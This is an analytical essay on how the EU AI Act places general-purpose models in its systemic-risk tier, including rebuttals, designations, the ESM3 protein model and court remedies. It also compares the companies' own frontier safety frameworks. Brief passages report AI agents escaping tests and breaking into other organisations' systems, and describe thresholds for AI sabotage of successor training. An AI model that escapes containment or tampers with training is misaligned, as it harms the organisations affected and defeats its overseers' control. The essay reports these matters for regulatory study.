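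Supporters of the objection can also answer the charge of circularity. After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission could therefore accept a rebuttal because of a model's safeguards and return the model to the tier if the provider removed them.

The Commission still has the better argument about safeguards that a provider adds around a finished model. Renotification depends on the provider noticing a problem and reporting it. Nobody can know that safeguards are nearly perfect without continual testing, which the tier requires.

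The rule is harder to defend when the mitigation changes what the model can do. A provider might remove most of the virology from its training data so that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. That is a mitigation, so it shouldn't count. But the guidelines also list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, so the same measure could support an argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. That argument would probably fail if the model still matched the leading models at programming and mathematics. The provider could then get no credit under either argument for permanently removing a serious risk.

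Hacker and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about what puts a model in the tier. They think a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the tier would include all of the most advanced models, even any that posed no such risk. The Commission reads the Act to mean that a model enters the tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities and leaves only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

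The text of the Act supports the Commission on this point. Under Article 51, meeting either condition is enough, and Article 52(2) treats a frontier model that poses no systemic risk as an exception its provider has to prove. The exception would have little purpose if such a model had never been in the tier. But under Article 52(2) the absence of systemic risk still decides the final outcome, so the two readings differ mainly on who has to prove it and what duties apply in the meantime. If a court preferred the scholars' reading, the Commission would find it harder to defend a blanket exclusion of mitigations.

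### What the decision changes

A rebuttal doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. Suppose the company in the example notifies the Commission on 1 March, passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 September and learns on 1 December that its arguments were accepted. It would have had the heavier duties for three months. If the Commission had accepted the arguments in August, the duties would presumably never have begun. But the Commission has no deadline for deciding, so the company can't plan on an answer by then.

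This is harsher than the DMA, under which a company has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission designates it.

An acceptance can also be temporary. The provider must notify the Commission again if it learns that the facts behind the decision have changed or will change substantially, or that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the company forecast 75% and the finished model scores 88%, it must notify the Commission, which may turn the acceptance into a rejection. An update to the model a year later could have the same effect. Even if nothing changes, the Commission can designate the model under Annex XIII.

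### What a provider can do after a rejection

The wording of Article 52(5) of the Act lets a provider request a reassessment only if the Commission designated its model. A provider whose rebuttal failed has no such right, because its model is in the tier on the basis of its presumed capabilities. Oddly, this is true even if newer models are far more capable than its own.

The Act doesn't mention a second rebuttal for the same model. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but Article 52 doesn't oblige the Commission to do so. Pre-training a new model would give the provider another chance to argue, but only about that model.

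The formal remedy is a lawsuit. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union normally gives companies two months to ask the General Court to annul decisions addressed to them. ByteDance did this, and an AI provider almost certainly could too, because a rejection of its rebuttal confirms that it has the heavier duties.

But going to court is slow. ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked the judges to suspend its duties during the case. Mondaq reports that the General Court refused in February 2024 but agreed to speed up the trial. The judgment still took until July 2024, and the Court of Justice didn't hear the appeal until May 2026.

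A provider can't count on new evidence in court, either. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court held that a company can't rely on rebuttal evidence it hadn't given the Commission. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* notes, in a summary of a case brought by Meta, that the court also judges a decision on the facts and law at the time the Commission made it. A poor benchmark result from the finished model would therefore probably come too late to help a provider that had forecast a better one.

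A company can win a challenge to its designation, as Meta did in June 2026 when the General Court annulled the gatekeeper designation of Facebook's Marketplace, though it upheld Messenger's. Meta had changed Marketplace in 2023, and the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer suited it, so the Commission hadn't sufficiently shown that Marketplace was an important gateway, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. But the judgment came almost three years after the designation, and the Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025 because it had too few business users, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). An AI provider that waited three years for a judgment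 might no longer be selling the model in question.

Competitors may also go to court. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has challenged the Commission's decision not to designate the Microsoft services. To overturn the acceptance of a rebuttal under the AI Act, a competitor would first have to learn of the decision, and would then normally have to show that it was directly and individually concerned by it.

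## When can the Commission designate a model, and how is a designation lifted?

The Commission can decide to place a model in the systemic-risk tier under two provisions of the AI Act. Under Article 52(1), it can designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider never notified the Commission about it. Under Article 52(4), it can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Article 52(1) is mainly for providers that broke the rules, but the Commission can use Article 52(4) even if the provider followed them.

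When the heavier duties begin depends on how the model entered the tier, although Article 52 sets no explicit date. Suppose a developer passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 September without notifying the Commission, and the Commission designates the model on 1 March. The heavier duties began in September, when the model met the condition, so the developer may already have been in breach of them for six months, as well as of the duty to notify. Suppose the Commission also designates another developer's model that day under Annex XIII, and this model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The Act provides no grace period, so unless the Commission allows one, the developer has to start assessing risks and reporting incidents at once.

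If a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but matches the leading models, the Commission could designate it under either Article 52(1) or Article 52(4). Article 52(1) covers it as worded, because the model presents systemic risks and nobody notified the Commission. But Article 52(4) is the safer basis, because under the Commission's guidelines the provider doesn't have to notify, and a court would probably dislike a decision that punished a provider for relying on those guidelines.

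Designation under Article 52(4) is also better for the provider than designation under Article 52(1), because only a provider designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment, according to the European Commission's text of Article 52. A provider designated under Article 52(1) may also have lost its chance to rebut the presumption, since it had to present its arguments with the notification it never sent.

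### The criteria in Annex XIII

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list that the Commission must take into account. It has seven entries:

- (a) The number of parameters. Larger models are usually more capable, but the annex sets no minimum.
- (b) The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens. Size is easy to count, while quality has no standard measure.
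- (c) Training compute. Prighter's *Annex XIII* has the full wording, which also lets the Commission work from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training.
- (d) The kinds of input and output, such as text or images. The Commission has to consider the state of the art for each kind, and also specific types of data such as biological sequences.
- (e) Benchmarks and other evaluations. These include how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.
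- (f) Whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The annex presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.
- (g) The number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

The alternatives in criterion (c) help when a provider keeps its compute secret. Say the Commission learns that a training run used 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If each Nvidia H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is enough for 7.1 million processor-hours. At 40% utilisation, the compute is

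7.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Newer processors perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, so the true figure could be several times higher. An estimate like this is a good reason to ask the provider questions, but it doesn't prove much.

The annex doesn't weight the criteria. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the decision should rest on an overall assessment, so a model doesn't enter the tier just because 10,000 businesses use it. Under the recital, systemic risk can also come from a model's reach alone, which suggests the Commission could designate a mediocre model that thousands of European companies build on. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so a designation based on popularity alone would be legally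 weak.

The Commission can make the annex's criteria more precise through a delegated act. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document from February 2026 that gave this work low priority. The Commission could draw on six reports from its research centre (JRC, 2025), which propose methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks. Until the Commission turns such methods into rules, it can still designate models, but a provider below the compute threshold can't tell from the annex whether its model is likely to be designated.

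### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can prompt a designation under Annex XIII with a formal warning called a "qualified alert". The European Commission appoints the panel's members for renewable 24-month terms, and they serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

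Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. If the panel merely suspects that a model is as capable as the most advanced models, its alert doesn't formally start the Annex XIII procedure. This probably matters little in practice, since the Commission can act on the same information on its own initiative.

An alert doesn't require the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

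### How the Commission gets its evidence

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request, and that the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one.

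Every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from providers of some open-source models, must document each model's number of parameters, input and output types, training data, and the compute and energy used. The Commission can therefore get most of the evidence on criteria (a) to (d) of Annex XIII from documentation that should already exist. It needs more evidence for criterion (e), because providers outside the systemic-risk tier don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

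Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access through the provider's usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article allows these evaluations only to check whether a provider complies with the Act when its answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the tier. Neither purpose clearly covers testing whether a model belongs in the tier.

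An alert from the panel may solve this problem. Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter" the panel raised, which could be whether a model should be in the tier. On that reading, a panel vote gives the Commission a firmer basis for testing a model outside the tier. The Commission can also avoid the question when the model is on sale or its weights are public, since it can test the model like any other customer.

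Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover, although any fine has to be proportionate.

### Could the Commission designate a biology model?

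*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a candidate for designation that is very different from a typical chatbot. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein, such as a stretch of its amino-acid sequence or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through a service with safety filters.

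The case for designation starts with the risk of biological weapons. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

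Their compute figure needs correcting. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 771 billion training tokens. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is 165 times less. For the version with 98 billion parameters, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23, and the reported figure would fit if the company went through the data a little more than twice. So the 10^24 probably belongs to the largest version. The version that worries Qureshi and colleagues most, because anyone can run it without filters, seems to be below even the 10^23 in the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models.

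Compute alone wouldn't rule out a designation. Against the seven criteria, the case looks like this:

| Criterion | ESM3 | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 billion to 98 billion | Weak for the smallest version |
| Training data | 771 billion tokens | Weak, as leading language models train on more than 10 trillion |
| Compute | About 10^24 FLOP, probably for the largest version | Weak, at a tenth of the presumption's threshold |
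| Inputs and outputs | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Strong, as the annex mentions biological sequences |
| Evaluations | At the frontier of protein design in 2024 | Uncertain without a comparison with newer models |
| Business users | Unknown | Unknown |
| End-users | Unknown, and downloads are hard to count | Unknown |

The strongest criterion is (d), which covers inputs and outputs. It refers to the state of the art for each kind of data, so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models and ignore how poorly it would perform on writing tasks.

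The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the protein model ESM3 could qualify, citing Recital 98. It says that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data. ESM3 also does several tasks that a biologist would call distinct, such as predicting a protein's structure and designing a new sequence. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind.

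That reference is weaker evidence than it looks. Large language models can also read and write biological sequences, so the reference has a purpose even if pure biology models are outside the Act. The guidelines are a bigger obstacle, because ESM3 doesn't meet their language criterion. It accepts a few keywords, but it produces proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems among those outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

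They see designation as the easiest short-term remedy, provided the Commission first adopts a broader reading of "general-purpose". They would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well. They also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would settle the question but take much longer.

EvolutionaryScale could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That defence is doubtful, though not hopeless, because the company offers commercial licences. And since it released ESM3 in 2024, it could claim the later compliance date for older models.

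A designation of ESM3 would probably fail in court under the current guidelines. The policy argument for designating it is better than the legal one, because a model that cannot write a letter might still be able to help design a pathogen.

### What happened to MetLife

The guidelines don't bind the Commission absolutely, so it could designate ESM3 anyway and argue that its earlier reading was too narrow. An American case shows the danger in this. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Council can place a non-bank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Like the Commission, it considers a statutory list of factors that have no fixed weights. The Council's list includes a firm's size, debts and connections to other firms.

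The council designated four firms: the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, and the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the company's designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

She found two main faults. The council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences, without admitting it had changed its approach. It also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

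EU courts apply different law, but they also expect the Commission to give good reasons for departing from its own guidelines and to keep its measures proportionate. The Commission would be wise to revise the guidelines before designating any biology models. It should also explain how likely the harm is. An argument that assumes a terrorist already has a laboratory, materials and expertise would have a similar weakness to the council's case against MetLife.

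The comparison isn't exact. The council lost even though it had years of the firms' accounts and regulatory filings and could model their failure on past crises. The Commission would be predicting harm from a recent technology with little history of disasters. European judges generally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, which could help it, but only if it has investigated the facts carefully.

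### How a provider gets a designation lifted

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, so a provider that thinks the original decision was a mistake has to go to court instead. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

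If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can request a reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider can ask again from 1 June 2028. The Commission must take each request into account, but it has no deadline for answering and doesn't have to reassess the model. Article 52 sets no waiting period after the Commission declines to reassess, so the provider could presumably try again as soon as it has new reasons.

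The American firms show what new reasons might look like. GE Capital sold so many of its businesses that its assets fell by more than half, and it cut its reliance on short-term borrowing. The council released it in June 2016. AIG sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses and left the list in September 2017. Prudential had changed much less when the council released it in October 2018. Its release owed more to a new analysis by the council, whose members had largely changed with the administration.

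Although a provider can't shrink a model the way GE Capital shrank, it can show that the number of business users has fallen or that newer models are far more capable. Suppose a model scored 80% on a set of hard programming tasks when the leading models scored 85%. A year later, the leading models score 85% on a harder set, and the older model scores 30%. That gap is an objective, detailed and new reason to reconsider the designation.

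Showing that rival models have improved may not be enough to get a designation lifted. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which helps a provider whose model has fallen behind, but the test in Article 52(5) is whether the model can still be considered to present systemic risks. If the Commission designated a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, improvements in rival models don't make it less dangerous. The provider would need evidence about the danger itself, such as laboratory trials that found no real benefit to users.

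The council has to review every designation at least once a year. The Commission has no such duty, so a model could stay in the tier long after it has fallen behind if its provider doesn't apply for reassessment. But the Commission designates single models, while the council designated whole firms. If a provider pre-trains a successor with less than 10^25 FLOP, the successor may start outside the tier, and the Commission would then have to build a new case to designate it. Reassessment may therefore hardly matter for models that are replaced every few months, but it is more useful to a provider whose model stays in products for years.

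### The record so far

By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have designated any model under either power. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of the models in the tier, but it did not appear to have done that either. The article sets no date for the first list. It also protects trade secrets, but a provider would struggle to argue that the name of a model on public sale is a secret. The list would help companies that modify other developers' models to work out their own duties.

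The AI Office's enforcement has instead concerned the duties of known providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent those requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. According to Mondaq, in the AI Office's work on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer, and a request by formal decision has more force. It isn't clear whether the same distinction applies to models. If it does, a provider could decline to hand over evidence for designating its model until the Commission requests it by formal decision.

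In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic requesting information about AI agents that had escaped from tests over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the AI Office sent the requests on the panel's advice. None of these reports mentions a qualified alert, so the panel may have influenced enforcement without issuing one.

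Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court's ruling on this question would also affect designation. If the Act doesn't cover a model before release, the Commission may have to wait until the model is on sale to use Annex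 XIII, even if the developer's own tests have already shown the danger.

### ChatGPT's designation under another law

On 31 August 2026, within days of the first requests, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. That decision does not affect whether the models behind ChatGPT are in the systemic-risk tier. The Digital Services Act covers the service, whichever model runs it. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

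The Commission needs much less evidence for such a decision. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months, so the Commission can usually start from the company's own figure. A company can dispute how to count users, but nobody has to predict how the service might help criminals. Under Annex XIII, by contrast, the number of users is only one of seven criteria, and no number is decisive.

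The Digital Services Act is also clearer about when a designation begins and ends. The stricter duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, which for ChatGPT means around the end of December 2026. The Commission must lift the designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a full year, whereas a provider designated under Annex XIII has no comparable threshold for having its designation lifted.

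## How do AI companies classify their own models?

The Commission had apparently designated no model by early December 2026, but the leading AI companies classify their own models with almost every major release, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a framework in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

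Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most detailed frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but version 2, from April 2025, still seems to be the current text.

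### Which dangers have tiers

Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons. The company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The policy's example is a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

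The third threshold, sabotage by the AI itself, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely in a way nobody could reverse. Anthropic thinks this could happen first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successor's training. The fourth threshold, automated R&D, covers models that can do the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up. For now, Anthropic assesses this capability only for AI research.

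OpenAI tracks dangers in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. In biology, the two levels resemble CB-1 and CB-2, since High means helping a novice make a known threat and Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. It studies less well understood dangers in separate research categories.

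Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. According to the independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The update also added "tracked" capability levels, presumably lower than the critical ones, in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) presents them as a way to spot and evaluate potential risks.

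Each developer chooses which dangers get a tier, and the lists differ. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. The company's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released, but the policy attaches no tier to that finding. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, though the policy didn't require this, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on that model's system card. Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

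Two companies can also name the same danger and set the threshold in different places. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is double the normal rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. The measures aren't identical, but a company that tripled its rate of progress through automation could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

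### How the companies test a model

All three companies first assess what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. The Commission similarly excludes mitigations when it considers rebuttals. The companies consider safeguards next, when they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

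Developers can easily repeat automated tests on many versions of a model. OpenAI follows these tests with "deep dives", which can include red-teaming, where specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. The notes on Anthropic's April card list automated evaluations, uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and assessments by third parties, on several snapshots of the model.

In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with the model and another works without it. If 60% of the first group write a workable laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in organism, compared with 30% of the second, the model has doubled the success rate on that task. The testers still have to judge how much of a real attack the task represents.

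Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its policy calls for an argument based on all the evidence rather than a set score. The result depends heavily on how well the testers bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that its October 2024 review found some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, but Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial error was low.

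Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. It also says it applies safeguards before that point.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

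The policy requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. Otherwise, the policy gives them no veto, although the trust can request an outside review. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

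Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews first and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's more recent post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. The post is vaguer about the panel, which "may" review these decisions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

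According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before the model is broadly deployed. The independent analysis of version 3.1 of the company's framework calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

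Everyone who can overrule a classification under these procedures works for the company or sits on a body within its own governance structure.

### What follows from crossing a threshold

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs them during development too, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is why Astra's Critical rating changed how OpenAI handled the model internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after version 2 appeared, objects that the framework doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a model is High but disagree about whether OpenAI may release it.

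Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model past CB-1, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers, access controls, continual searches for ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. Past CB-2, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. For the industry, it recommends a much stricter standard at CB-2, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting such standards alone.

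Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version commits Anthropic to delay in narrower circumstances, though it can still choose to pause in others. One such circumstance is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

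| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated R&D | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| With or without safeguards? | Without for the thresholds; with for the overall risk | Without for the level; with for the release decision | Without for the level; with for the safety case |
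| Before internal use, or only before release? | Risk Reports cover some internal models; an analysis is due within 30 days of finding that one poses significantly greater risks | Safety review before internal use and again before release | Before release, and for large internal deployments at the AI research levels |
| What the company publishes | System cards, redacted Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals | System cards with results and safeguards | Model cards, and framework reports for some models |

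Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public hub with short summaries of each model's tests and safeguards. The summaries are easier to read than the cards but leave out most of the evidence.

### How Meta, xAI and DeepSeek differ

Under its 2025 framework, Meta identifies specific catastrophes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta classifies the model as critical and stops development. A high-risk model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe but wouldn't make it possible, and Meta doesn't release it until safeguards reduce the risk. Good safeguards can therefore move a model into a lower tier at Meta, but not at OpenAI.

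xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits on model behaviour. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders can check such a rule more easily than a judgement about "significant help". But the model is tested with its safeguards on, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could do after getting around them.

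METR's list, which predates the frameworks' 2026 revisions, includes no developer from mainland China, so it omits DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers. A company can test its models without publishing a framework, but outsiders then can't tell what result would make it hold a model back.

### From test to tier: Claude Opus 5.5

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. It also found no sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, follows the same pattern.

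The first result, on CB-1, needed the least proof because Anthropic already considered comparable models past this threshold. The company tests for CB-1 by checking whether a model gives useful help with the steps that would stop a novice. It would need strong evidence that a new flagship model was weak in biology to place it below the threshold. Saying the threshold is "treated as reached" is also a weaker claim than saying that a student with Opus 5.5 could build a weapon. The classification probably added little to Anthropic's costs, because it already runs such models under ASL-3 protections.

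CB-2 is harder to test. To reach it, a model would have to replace a leading specialist throughout the work, from designing an agent and checking that it works to preparing and spreading it. Testers can't safely carry out that work, and with only a few hundred such specialists, a large trial is impractical. They have to divide the problem into safer tasks and ask experts whether the model's mistakes would derail a real project. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty. The classification relies on inferring from the gaps experts find that a team would still need the specialist. That inference could be wrong if better prompting would have closed those gaps.

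For automated R&D, the policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

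A footnote in the policy shows how demanding this is. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Nor is it enough for AI to offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep overall progress constant.

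The main evidence came from Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, though it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the footnote's example, that would be a gain of

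9^1.97 ≈ 76,

compared with 81 at the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no.

The September result was therefore defensible but close. With a factor of 1.97, a small change in Anthropic's own estimate of normal progress would decide whether the rate had doubled. A comparison with earlier models can't settle the question either, because the pace of research depends on the whole company. Such comparisons work for the abilities of a single model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, could point out that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

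On 9 November, Anthropic said in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". If Anthropic waited for benchmark results, it would make the decision only after the research that produced them.

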